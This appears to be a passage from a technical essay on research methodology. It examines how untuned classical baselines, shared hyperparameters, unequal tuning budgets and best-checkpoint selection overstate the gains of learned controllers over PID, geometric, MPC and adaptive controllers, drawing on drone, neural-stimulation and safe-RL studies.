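On the plain quadrotor, the learned controller does better on all three measures. On the drone with an arm, the geometric controller has the higher reward, although the learned one has the lower position error. The reward penalizes yaw error, and on both drones the controller with the lower yaw error also has the higher reward, which probably explains much of the difference between the two drones. On the plain quadrotor, the geometric controller's position error has a standard deviation larger than its mean, so a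 few bad flights probably raise its average considerably.

In the abstract of the published version, Kunapuli and colleagues write that geometric control is "on par or better than RL in most practical settings". This is too favorable to classical control and does not fit their results for the plain quadrotor. On their project page, they conclude that "there is no clear winner", which is closer to their numbers.

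They also did not rerun the earlier papers' experiments with a better baseline. Their results show that the unequal allowances can create a false improvement of the size reported, but not how much of any particular published result is false.

### Where the learned controller stays ahead

The case for learning is clearest in ball catching, where the drone must move the tip of its arm to meet a ball flying towards it. Kunapuli and colleagues used controllers tuned or trained for hover, since the task amounts to reaching a new position quickly. With 0.79 seconds to react, the learned policy caught 65% of balls and the geometric controller 30%. With 1.53 seconds, they caught 100% and 49%, and with about two seconds both caught nearly everything. A second policy, which observed only the drone's centre of mass, as the geometric controller does, also beat that controller at every setting except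 the slowest. The geometric controller's slowness is therefore more likely due to its two-loop structure than to what it observes.

The learned controller also handled unknown plants better. Kunapuli and colleagues trained or tuned three versions of each controller, with 0%, 20% and 40% variation in the quadrotor's mass, inertia and thrust, then tested them with variation of up to 20%. The three learned policies scored between 13.3 and 13.6, and the three geometric controllers between 11.8 and 12.2. The project page wrongly describes the geometric controller as more robust to such variation.

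Some of this gap may be shortfall too. If the drone is 20% heavier than the controller assumes, the outer loop above leaves it hovering below the target by $0.2g/K_p$, or about 20 cm with $K_p = 10$, and no choice of gains removes the offset completely. Classical controllers can correct this with an integral term or an online estimate of the mass, but the geometric controllers in this test had neither.

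The gap was smaller in the previous section's test with motor lag and saturation. There the geometric controller scored slightly lower when tuned on the test conditions than when tuned on the simpler model. Tuning on the test conditions should not make a controller worse, so either the difference is noise or the search did not find the best gains.

### Anti-windup and a simulated neural population

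*History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (Pagadala, 2026) provides the second detailed case. It simulates 64 neurons that fire more often under brighter light. Every 50 milliseconds, the controller sets the light level between 0 and 1 to make the average firing rate follow a series of targets between 12 and 40 Hz, each held for 1.5 seconds. A multiplier called the sensitivity, whose value is hidden from every controller, scales how strongly the neurons respond to the light.

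The learned controller is a small neural network that predicts the next firing rate from the last four rates, the last four light levels and a candidate light level. At each step it tries 101 candidates and picks the one that minimizes the predicted error plus a penalty for bright light and abrupt changes. The baseline is a PI controller, which is PID without the derivative term. Pagadala chose its two gains from a grid of 400 pairs on development plants, then tested everything on 50 plants not used in training or tuning, with the analysis fixed in advance.

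When the sensitivity is low, even full light cannot reach the higher targets, and a plain PI controller suffers from windup. The error persists, so the integral term keeps growing although the light is already at its limit. When the target drops, the integral has to shrink before the light can dim. Suppose full light falls 5 Hz short of a target for 1.5 seconds, and the next target is 10 Hz below what full light produces. If we ignore the proportional term, the light stays fully on for another 0.75 seconds, half the new target's duration.

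Anti-windup prevents this. In the version that Pagadala used, back-calculation, the integral term $I$ changes according to

$$\dot I = K_i e + k_t\,(u_{\text{applied}} - u),$$

where $u$ is the command that the controller computes and $u_{\text{applied}}$ is that command after clipping to the allowed range. Within the range the extra term is zero. Beyond it, the term pulls the integral back. A simpler method freezes the integral whenever the command is at its limit.

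The table gives mean tracking error in Hz. The last column shows results for a classical adaptive controller, which uses a linear model to predict the next rate and updates the model's ten coefficients after every step.

| Sensitivity | PI | PI with anti-windup | Network | Adaptive linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.32 | 2.84 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
| 0.6 | 1.87 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| 0.7 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
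| 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| 1.4 | 1.39 | 1.54 | 4.47 | 1.28 |

At a sensitivity of 0.5, the network's lead over PI falls from 1.53 Hz to 0.06 Hz once the PI controller has anti-windup. At 0.7, the network goes from 0.09 Hz ahead to 0.10 Hz behind. Anti-windup does not account for all of this change, because Pagadala also retuned the gains, raising the integral gain from 0.20 to 0.25. The retuned controller was slightly worse than plain PI at sensitivities of 1.1 and above. The calculation is the same as in the invented example, with the best version of the baseline in each study used in place of a properly tuned one.

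| Comparison | Measured improvement | Baseline shortfall | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, default gains | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Drone with arm, no feedforward | 1.68 points | 1.85 points | −0.17 points |
| Neurons at sensitivity 0.5, no anti-windup | 1.53 Hz | 1.47 Hz | 0.06 Hz |

Pagadala also describes two problems with the baselines in an earlier phase of the project, when the learned controller had appeared to do better at low sensitivity. The best integral gain was on the edge of the search grid, so a better one probably lay outside it. The adaptive linear controller was barely adapting, since switching off its updates changed the error by less than 0.01 Hz. Both baselines had run without obvious problems and produced plausible numbers. After Pagadala corrected them, most of the learned controller's advantage disappeared.

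### A learned controller that beat the stronger baseline

The network failed at high sensitivity because its predicted response to light hardly changed from plant to plant. Pagadala's remedy was to estimate the sensitivity while the controller runs. The estimator starts from a fixed linear model and splits its prediction into a part $a_t$ due to present and recent light and a part $b_t$ due to everything else:

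$$\hat y_{t+1} = b_t + \hat s_t\,a_t.$$

After each step it corrects the multiplier $\hat s$ in proportion to the prediction error,

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \hat s_t + k_t\,(y_{t+1} - \hat y_{t+1}), \qquad k_t = \frac{P_t\,a_t}{0.98 + a_t^2 P_t},$$

where $P_t$ measures how uncertain the estimate still is. The value 0.98 makes old data count a little less at each step. The estimate rose in step with the true sensitivity on every plant.

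With this estimate as a tenth input, the network beat the PI controller with anti-windup at all nine sensitivities on another 50 untouched plants. Its error was lower by 0.025 to 0.273 Hz, or 2% to 18% of the PI controller's error. With four times as much noise in the neurons, the network still had the lower average error, but the PI controller had the lower error at the highest sensitivity.

This is good evidence because the baseline had already been repaired, but it is stronger evidence for adaptation than for neural networks. Over the nine sensitivities, the adaptive linear controller averaged 1.343 Hz, the improved network 1.355 Hz, and PI 1.446 Hz.

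The PI controller also never received the sensitivity estimate. In the first set of tests, Pagadala included a reference PI controller with gains matched to the true sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 1.4, its error was 1.07 Hz, and the improved network's was 1.26 Hz on different plants of the same kind. The reference controller can't be used in practice because it needs the exact sensitivity, but a PI controller that adjusts its gains to the online estimate, which Pagadala didn't test, might match the network.

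### How common weak baselines are

Nobody seems to have counted weak baselines across control research, and Kunapuli and colleagues' survey covers only a handful of papers. The best count comes from a neighbouring field, which uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical solvers. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 82 articles that compared the two approaches, and 76 of them claimed that machine learning was better.

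McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules to those 76 articles. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because any solver can be made faster by accepting lower accuracy, and the standard solver had to be an efficient one for the problem. Sixty articles (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and fourteen passed. The 79% applies only to articles that claimed a win. If anything, the count of 60 is low, because McGreivy and Hakim gave a pass when they were unsure.

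They also reran ten of the articles' comparisons with a stronger baseline. In seven, the standard solver now beat the learned one. The ten came mostly from highly cited articles on simple geometries, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

The 79% figure cannot be assumed to hold for controllers, because McGreivy and Hakim excluded control problems and the articles they reviewed compare speed, not quality of control. But the first rule has a direct counterpart for controllers, which is to compare them at equal cost. The autoscaler study in the previous section did not do this.

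### Checks for a strong baseline

A program should choose the baseline's gains by scoring them on the measure the study will report, with separate episodes for tuning and reporting. Hand tuning can fall well short. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) controls a simulated running cheetah with a classical rhythm generator that drives the leg joints. The controller's mean return was 91.5 with hand-tuned parameters and 221.8 after an evolutionary search over the same parameters. For PID loops, the paper uses relay autotuning, which switches the actuator back and forth until the plant oscillates steadily, then converts the size and period of the oscillation into gains. This is quick and needs no model, but the conversion rules aim for a generally good response rather than a particular score, so the resulting gains are best treated as a starting point.

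A classical baseline should be tuned under the conditions in which it will be tested. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, adopts Kunapuli and colleagues' fairness principles but departs from one of them. Huang tuned the PID and geometric controllers once, hovering in calm air, and tested them in winds of up to 12 m/s, but trained four of the five kinds of PPO policy in wind that changed every episode. Huang's aim was to compare training winds, not to rank controllers, and Huang argues that adjusting gains to the wind would amount to knowing the wind. But a single set of gains tuned over many random winds would contain no more information about the wind than a policy trained in the same winds. The geometric controller still flew without a crash. The PID controller proved fragile, which may be partly due to the calm-air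 tuning.

A chosen setting on the edge of the search range, as in Pagadala's first grid, means that the range was too narrow. The width of the range can also decide a ranking by itself. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) found this in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller*, a study of classical controllers only. They gave each method twelve candidate settings. Tuning moved sliding-mode control, which pushes hard towards the path until the error enters a thin band, from last place, with an error of 1.105 m, to first, with 0.115 m. It kept its lead on 50 fresh flights, with 0.128 m. But one of its gains had a wider search range than the other controllers' settings, and when the researchers narrowed that range to match, the error rose to 0.228 m, about level with PID and LQR.

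Comparing each controller with its own simpler versions can reveal poor tuning. A PD controller is a PID controller with the integral gain at zero, so a well-tuned PID controller cannot be truly worse than a PD controller on the conditions it was tuned for. In Kunapuli and colleagues' hover task, the geometric controller's score fell from 13.76 without an integral term to 9.96 with an automatically tuned one. Either the search failed or its range excluded values near zero. Windup may have lowered the score, since the drone starts up to 2 m from its target on each axis and the integral grows during the approach. The result is not evidence against integral terms. Switching off one component at a time also catches faults like Pagadala's inactive adaptation.

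A fair comparison gives both controllers the same information. In *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID* (2025), a learned controller beat a carefully tuned PID controller at balancing a ball on a drone. The researchers attribute this to the policy's richer measurements, not to better tuning or its nonlinearity. If so, a classical controller that uses the same measurements, such as LQR, would be a stronger baseline than PID. For MPC, the counterpart of feedforward is preview, which gives the optimiser the coming stretch of the path instead of having it assume that the present target will stay fixed. In Dao and colleagues' fresh flights, preview cut the tuned MPC's error from 0.370 m to 0.268 m.

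MPC needs enough computation as well as good weights. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, a study of underwater vehicles, uses a planner that looks only 20 steps ahead, and acknowledges that the planner's completion rate may understate what MPC can do. Rerunning the planner with twice the horizon would show whether the method or the computation budget limits its performance.

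A paper should also report the search ranges, the chosen values and the number of settings tried. Kunapuli and colleagues describe their tuning more fully than most, but they do not give the number of trials. Their scores for the geometric controller are therefore a lower bound on what is possible with its eight gains, and a reader cannot tell how close those scores are to the best.

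## Shared hyperparameters and tuning budgets

A baseline can also perform poorly because it runs on settings chosen for its competitor. Identical settings may suit one method better than the other, so a difference in performance may come partly from the settings, even though the comparison looks fair.

### Why identical settings can mislead

Let $J_A(h)$ and $J_B(h)$ be the mean costs of a new method A and a baseline B at settings $h$. Let $h_A$ be the settings that give A its lowest cost, and $h_B$ those that give B its lowest. If both methods run at $h_A$, then

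$$J_B(h_A) - J_A(h_A) \;\ge\; J_B(h_B) - J_A(h_A),$$

because B's cost at any settings is at least its cost at its own best. The left side is the improvement that the study measures, and the right side is the improvement with each method at its best. They are equal only if $h_A$ also happens to be a best choice for B. Otherwise the study overstates the improvement by $J_B(h_A) - J_B(h_B)$. This excess is baseline shortfall, $S$.

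Suppose that both controllers in the invented example can send commands to the plant either 25 or 100 times a second. The baseline does better at the fast rate, because it reacts sooner to disturbances. The learned controller does better at the slow one. Its training uses a discount factor of 0.99, which gives little weight to anything more than about 100 steps ahead, and 100 steps cover four seconds at 25 Hz but only one second at 100 Hz. The researcher retunes the baseline's gains at each rate and finds these mean costs:

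| Controller | 25 Hz | 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 106 | 100 |
| Learned | 97 | 104 |

The learned controller is ahead by 9 units when both controllers run at 25 Hz and behind by 4 when both run at 100 Hz. When each runs at its better rate, the improvement is 3, as before.

When methods A and B share hyperparameters that suit neither, the measured improvement of A over B can be too large or too small. It equals the true improvement, plus the performance B loses under the shared settings, minus the performance A loses.

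This applies only to settings the researcher can choose. If the plant's electronics accept only 25 commands a second, the baseline cannot achieve its cost of 100, and the real improvement on that plant is 9 units.

### What "matched" means for a classical controller

LQR has no clip range and PPO has no solver, so a learned and a classical controller share few settings in the literal sense. What they share is mostly the definition of the task. A reasonable division looks like this:

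| Setting | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Action limits | Equal | They belong to the plant. A controller with more force available has an easier task. |
| Observations | Equal access | Both sides get the same sensors, noise, delay and view of the path ahead, and may use or ignore them. |
| Control rate | Equal ceiling | The hardware sets the fastest rate, and either side may run slower. |
| Cost weights | Equal in the score, free inside the controller | The score defines the task. Internal weights are tuning constants. |
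| Horizon | Free, within the time allowed per command | A longer MPC horizon takes longer to solve. A discount factor costs nothing at run time. |

Unless the plant meets the conditions under which LQR is optimal, LQR or MPC may achieve a lower score with cost weights that differ from the $Q$ and $R$ used for scoring. A researcher who makes the weights match for the sake of fairness takes away the classical controllers' main tuning constants.

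Matching horizons can hurt too, because an MPC solver limited to 10 milliseconds may be unable to plan over the roughly 100 steps that a discount factor of 0.99 covers. Both controllers can instead share the time limit, and the MPC designer then picks the best horizon that fits.

### A clip range that reversed a ranking

Identical settings seem most natural when both methods are learned and share most of their hyperparameter names. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) compared such methods on safe reinforcement learning, where a simulated robot earns reward but must keep a separate safety cost, for example from touching hazards, below 25 per episode. Three of the methods, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O, are versions of PPO that penalise the safety cost in different ways. A fourth, FOCOPS, does not use PPO's clip range $\epsilon$, the band that confines each update, and limits the size of its updates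 by other means.

The shared settings came from Brax, a simulation library, whose defaults suit locomotion without safety limits. They include a clip range of 0.3. In a sweep with three training seeds per setting, Tomilin and colleagues lowered it to 0.1 and changed nothing else. The rewards before and after were:

| Task | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a goal | 25.3 → 81.2 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 50.3 |
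| Reach with a two-link arm | 38.0 → 108.7 | 48.8 → 94.6 | 28.9 → 116.4 | 112.9 |
| Drive to a series of goals | 33.9 → 37.2 | 34.0 → 37.3 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 36.8 |

On the block-pushing task, FOCOPS got much more reward than all three at the shared settings, but much less once the clip range was 0.1. The three had safety costs of 24.9, 25.1 and 25.9, so they did not get the extra reward by ignoring the safety limit.

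Comparing the tuned PPO methods with FOCOPS at its defaults would also be unfair, this time to FOCOPS. In a second sweep with longer runs, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the FOCOPS setting that penalises large updates, and FOCOPS's reward on the block-pushing task rose from 52.8 to 71.2. With both sides tuned, the PPO methods lead on that task by about 10 points instead of 31. But on the arm task, FOCOPS reached 131.0 with another of its settings changed, more than any of the three PPO methods achieved in either sweep.

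The benchmark's main results still use a clip range of 0.3 and present PPOLag as safe but unable to reach high rewards. The sweep suggests that much of this weakness, at least on the easier tasks, comes from the clip range. The best value may be lower than 0.1, which was the smallest of the three values in the sweep and the best on every task.

PPO's sensitivity to its hyperparameters is not unusual. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied the hyperparameters of three learning algorithms, including PPO, on a range of control tasks. The worst value they tried performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

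### Weak and strong starting points

A baseline can be weak even when it uses the same hyperparameters as the new method, because two programs that implement the same algorithm can perform very differently. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence of this in *RLDiscover*. Their system uses a language model to rewrite parts of a learning algorithm's code, screens about 230 candidate programs per task by training controllers with them, and keeps the best. On nine simulated locomotion tasks, they ran the search twice for SAC, a common learning algorithm, starting once from their own standard implementation and once from well-known open-source code. Both starting programs used the same network size and hyperparameters.

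From their own implementation, the mean improvement was 35.0%. From the open-source code it was 9.2%, and the median was 2.6%. These are the returns on four of the tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | Own start | After search | Open-source start | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Cheetah run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
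| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |

On HalfCheetah, the search from the weaker start produced a 78% improvement, but the result was still 18% below the unmodified open-source program. The improved algorithm did worse than the open-source one on four of the nine tasks, including HalfCheetah. On the other five it did better, and on Walker2d it also beat everything that came out of the stronger start, so the search does find useful changes. But the 35% figure alone gives a poor idea of how useful they are.

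The remaining 9.2% is uncertain as well. Li and colleagues divided each improvement by the combined seed spread, $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations over three training seeds before and after the search. On HalfCheetah, the improvement of 62 points is 0.24 of that spread, and on six of the nine tasks the improvement is smaller than the spread. Scores rose on all nine tasks, which would be unlikely if the changes did nothing, but choosing the best of many candidates biases every result upward.

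Li and colleagues reran the selected programs before reporting their scores, to reduce the effect of luck in selection. The rerun score was lower than the selection score on seven of the nine tasks where they evolved PPO and DQN (an algorithm for discrete actions). However, their protocol lists the same three training seeds for the final selection and the reported results, so the reruns may not remove all the luck.

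The budgets were also unequal. The search used about 87 GPU-hours per task, while the starting programs kept their hyperparameters fixed. Ordinary tuning with the same GPU-hours might have produced some of the 9.2%, but the study doesn't show how much.

### Lessons from 160,000 training runs

The largest study of tuning concerns offline policy learning, which trains a policy on recorded data without running the plant. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained five algorithms on all 114 of their datasets and another five on only the 57 continuous-control datasets, with up to about 200 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm on each dataset. None of the ten is a classical controller, but the study measures how a comparison changes as its tuning budget grows.

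Omi and colleagues found that tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms as well as their scores. They ran the original code for several published methods with its authors' recommended settings, or the closest available ones, and compared the results with their own tuned versions on 49 datasets. An algorithm called BCQ was ahead of another called IQL with the recommended settings but behind it after tuning.

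Simple methods also benefited from tuning. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons. Once tuned, it ranked in the middle on continuous control, and a version that uses only the better recordings ranked first on Atari games. Classical controllers may be undertuned too, since researchers have little reason to tune a method they treat as a simple reference.

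The best score found in a search rose quickly, with most of the improvement on the continuous-control tasks coming in the first 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a researcher who stops tuning when the scores level off may still rank them incorrectly.

Omi and colleagues also compared the variation between hyperparameter settings with the variation between training seeds. Settings mattered more in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outliers. A study that runs many seeds with one setting therefore usually misses the larger source of variation. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources were about equal, so seeds become more important once a search has found good settings.

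Default settings are a poor substitute for tuning. On 25 tasks, the defaults of a standard library had an interquartile mean score of 0.47, which is the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores. On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the policy that recorded the data. Omi and colleagues then built better defaults by taking the median of the settings that had worked best on other tasks. These scored 0.70, and full tuning on each task scored 0.93. The autoscaler study described earlier ran its learning algorithms mostly on library defaults, so it may have understated how well they can perform.

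Omi and colleagues conclude that a pilot experiment against weak baselines is nearly uninformative, because an apparent improvement may only reflect the baseline's settings. They ask researchers to run baselines with the same environment version, score normalisation, number of test episodes and checkpoint selection rule as the new method, and to copy numbers from earlier papers only if all of these match.

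### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

Tuning brings in selection bias, $C$, as well as removing shortfall. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why, and in terms of cost the argument is short. Let $\hat J(h)$ be the measured cost at settings $h$, which equals the true cost $J(h)$ plus noise that averages to zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_h \hat J(h)\Big] \;\le\; \min_h J(h).$$

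The lowest measured cost among the settings tried is on average below that setting's true cost, because a setting can score lowest partly by luck. The bias grows as a researcher tries more settings, even if they are all equally good.

In the invented example, the learned controller's cost has a standard deviation of 3 between training seeds. Suppose the researcher tries ten equally good settings, trains once with each, and evaluates each controller on enough episodes that the scores differ only because of the seed. The best of the ten scores will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean of 97, or 92.4. If the researcher reports that score, the improvement will appear to be 7.6 units when it is really 3.

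With the same number of tuning trials, the baseline has less selection bias than the learned controller. Its only noise comes from the episodes, and running 400 per setting reduces the standard error to 1. If ten settings were equally good, the best-scoring one would then look about 1.5 units better than it really is, compared with 4.6 for the learned controller.

The effect can be far larger in practice. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing up in as few steps as possible. They used random search and an evolutionary search program called DEHB. On the single seed used for tuning, DEHB's settings took 70.6 steps and random search's took 77.8. On ten new seeds, DEHB's settings took 341.3 steps and random search's took 136.8. Tuning DEHB on five seeds did not help. Its settings took 79.3 steps in tuning and 465.1 on new seeds, where 500 means outright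 failure.

Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning the new method and every baseline on one set of seeds and reporting their results on another. They specifically call it unfair to report the new method on its tuning seeds but the baselines on new ones. The equivalent for a classical controller is to tune it on one set of episodes and report its results on another.

Patterson and colleagues recommend much the same procedure in two stages. The researcher runs a search with a few seeds per setting, then retrains the winner with many new seeds and reports only the new results. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen settings, but the search may not have found the best ones. The narrow confidence interval from the second stage does not account for that risk, so the method might achieve a lower control cost with its best settings than the one reported.

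Small searches lead to wrong conclusions more often on some tasks than on others. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran four learning algorithms 250 times at every setting on six small tasks to establish the correct ranking. They then drew small samples from those runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With three runs per setting, the simulated papers' rankings were wrong between 7% and 54% of the time, depending on the task. The range was 0% to 31% with ten runs and 0% to 22% with thirty. The errors nearly vanished only at 100 runs.

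A tuning program that runs each setting only three times can misjudge it, partly because training often either works or fails. When the learning algorithm DQN was trained to balance a pole with fixed settings, about 70% of runs ended near a return of 20 and the other 30% near 250. All three runs would therefore fail about a third of the time, and the program would discard a setting whose true average return is near 90.

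The 2023 guide also suggests resampling the search results many times and choosing the best setting in each resample, to show how uncertain the tuned score is. The spread is informative, but the score is still too favourable because each resample reports the best of several noisy averages. Evaluating the chosen setting on new seeds is a safer way to correct this bias.

### Equal trials, equal compute, or each side at its best

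Researchers disagree about what a fair tuning budget is, and for a learned and a classical controller the choice makes a large difference.

Equal trials means trying the same number of settings for each algorithm. The 2023 guide treats this as a minimum. If an algorithm with one hyperparameter gets six values, an algorithm with two should get six combinations, for example three values of one and two of the other. The rule is easy to check, and it stops an author from trying hundreds of settings for a new method and a handful for the baseline. But it does not make the searches equally good. Eimer and colleagues found that the tuning method DEHB, with 64 runs, did slightly better on three video-game tasks than settings the original researchers had found with 810 runs.

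Giving learned and classical controllers equal numbers of trials also favors the learned ones, because their trials are much larger. One trial of a PID controller takes a few hundred episodes, while one trial of PPO takes a complete training run, which is itself a search over thousands of parameters. The drone policy in the previous section learned from 200 million simulated steps. With 500-step episodes and 200 episodes per candidate set of gains, that many steps would be enough to test 2,000 candidates for the classical controller.

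Equal compute counts those steps, or the hours of processor time, including training and discarded trials. This is the right measure for an engineer choosing between approaches with a fixed compute budget, and it would reveal the 87 GPU-hours in Li and colleagues' comparison. Eimer and colleagues add that a budget in hours needs comparable hardware on both sides, which is difficult here because policies usually train on GPUs while an MPC solver often runs on a CPU. A classical controller also can't always use the full budget. Eight gains may reach their best values after a few hundred trials, and the remaining compute would be wasted.

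The third option is to tune each controller until further trials stop helping. This matches the definition of the true improvement, and it compares the controllers after engineers have tuned both properly. It is hard to know when to stop, since Omi and colleagues found that scores levelled off before the rankings did. This can also be the wrong comparison for an operator, who may never be able to find the best possible settings. As Patterson and colleagues note in their guide, nobody can test dozens of settings on a working data-centre cooling system.

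For such cases the 2024 benchmark has a stricter test that requires each algorithm to use one setting on all tasks. The researcher chooses the setting with a few runs per task, then re-evaluates it with many more. One of the four algorithms looked reliable when tuned separately for each task, but with a single setting for all six it did worse than random actions on two. For controllers, the equivalent would be one set of gains, and one set of PPO hyperparameters, for a whole family of plants. This test favors methods that are easy to set up, which factories often need.

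The third option is the most defensible basis for claiming that a learned controller controls a plant better, provided that the paper shows how the cost on fresh seeds and episodes fell as the budget grew. A plot of that cost against simulated steps, with one curve for each side, also covers the other two options, because a reader can compare the curves at equal steps or mark the trials along them. If the curves cross, which controller is better depends on the budget, and the paper should give the crossing point.

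When such a plot would take too much compute, the researcher can deliberately favor the baseline. The 2023 guide suggests risking a small advantage for it, because authors know their own method better and have spent months adjusting it. Giving a classical baseline this advantage takes little time, since a PID search can have a far larger budget than the learner and still finish first. If the learned controller still wins, its improvement is probably no larger than it would have been with equal effort on both sides.

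## How evaluation during training overstates improvement

Choosing the best checkpoint from a training run inflates a learned controller's score, just as choosing the best hyperparameter setting does. A run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and the highest logged score is partly the result of easy episodes. Reporting that score introduces selection bias, $C$. Evaluation during training also tends to use the same conditions as training, which adds to the mismatch $M$.

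### What an evaluation callback does

An evaluation callback is a routine that the training program runs at set intervals. With its default settings, the one in Stable-Baselines3 works like this:

1. After every 10,000 calls to the simulator's step function, training pauses.
2. The current controller runs five episodes in a separate copy of the simulator, without the random variation it uses for exploration.
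3. The callback averages the five returns and logs the result.
4. If the average is the highest so far, and the researcher has specified a folder for the best model, the callback saves the current parameters there, overwriting the previous best.
5. Training resumes.

The callback never tests the saved controller again. If a mediocre checkpoint happens to get five easy episodes, every later checkpoint has to beat that score, so a better controller may fail to replace it.

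The number of evaluations depends on how many simulators run in parallel, which papers often leave out. If evaluation happens every 10,000 simulator calls, a million training steps with one simulator contain 100 evaluations. With 16 simulators, each call advances all of them, so the same million steps contain only six evaluations unless the researcher shortens the interval.

A training run produces several controllers. *Practical Tips for Reliable RL* (Raffin, 2023) shows the folder that a companion tool to Stable-Baselines3 writes for each experiment. It contains the best model according to the evaluations, the final model, periodic checkpoints and the full evaluation log. In a paper, "the trained policy" could mean the best model or the final one, and the two can perform very differently.

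### The size of the selection bias

Suppose a run has $K$ checkpoints that all have the same true mean cost $J$. Evaluation scores each on $n$ fresh episodes. If the cost varies between episodes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the scores are

$$\hat J_k = J + s\,\varepsilon_k, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_k$ are independent and roughly standard normal. The researcher reports the lowest score. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the lowest of $K$ errors is on average as far below zero as the highest is above it, so

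$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_k \hat J_k\Big] = J - s\,m_K, \qquad m_K = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_K)\big].$$

The largest of $K$ errors is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. Therefore

$$m_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx.$$

Numerical integration gives 1.54 for 10 checkpoints, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. A short argument shows why the growth is so slow. For any $t>0$,

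$$e^{t\,m_K} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_k\varepsilon_k}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_k}\big] = K e^{t^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and setting $t=\sqrt{2\ln K}$ gives $m_K \le \sqrt{2\ln K}$.

In the invented example, $\sigma = 20$ and $n = 20$, so $s = 20/\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. With 50 checkpoints the bias is $2.25 \times 4.5 \approx 10$, so a controller with a true cost of 97 appears to have a cost of 87. The researcher scores the baseline once, with no checkpoints to choose from, so its score equals its true cost of 100 on average. The improvement appears to be 13% when it is 3%.

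If the researcher also leaves the baseline on its default gains, which give a cost of 110, the apparent improvement is 23 units, or 21%. Of those 23 units, 3 come from better control, 10 from the untuned baseline and 10 from selection bias.

The table shows the bias in units of cost for other evaluation schedules.

| Checkpoints | 5 episodes each | 20 episodes | 100 episodes | 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
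| 10 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.4 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

Only the last column has a bias smaller than the true improvement of 3. The number of episodes per checkpoint affects the bias much more than the number of checkpoints. Scoring 10 checkpoints on 100 episodes each takes the same 1,000 episodes as scoring 50 checkpoints on 20 episodes each, but has less than a third of the bias.

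More training seeds do not help. If a researcher trains ten controllers and averages their best scores, the average will be close to 87. The true costs have a standard deviation of 3 across seeds, and the luck in the best score has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{3^2+2.1^2}/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.2$. The confidence interval will be narrow and far from 97.

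The effect has long been known as the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) cites descriptions of it from 1984 and 2006. The effect can occur even when the evaluation is careful and every score in the log is an unbiased estimate of its own checkpoint's performance.

### Stopping at a threshold

A related bias arises when researchers stop training based on a noisy score. For example, Stable-Baselines3 has a callback that stops training once the mean evaluation reward reaches a threshold, and researchers may then report that the controller solved the task and how many steps it took.

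Suppose the threshold in the invented example is a cost of 90. The controller's true cost stays at 97, so it never reaches the threshold. But each 20-episode evaluation has about a 6% chance of scoring below 90, so the chance that at least one of 50 evaluations does is about 95%.

### When the checkpoints really differ

So far all the checkpoints have been equally good, which makes choosing among them pointless. In real runs some are better than others, and the evaluation scores help to find them. Suppose the true costs of the checkpoints vary around the run's average with standard deviation $\tau$, also normally. The best score is then about $m_K\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$ below the average, and it splits into

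$$\underbrace{\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\,m_K}_{\text{better control}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\,m_K}_{\text{luck}}.$$

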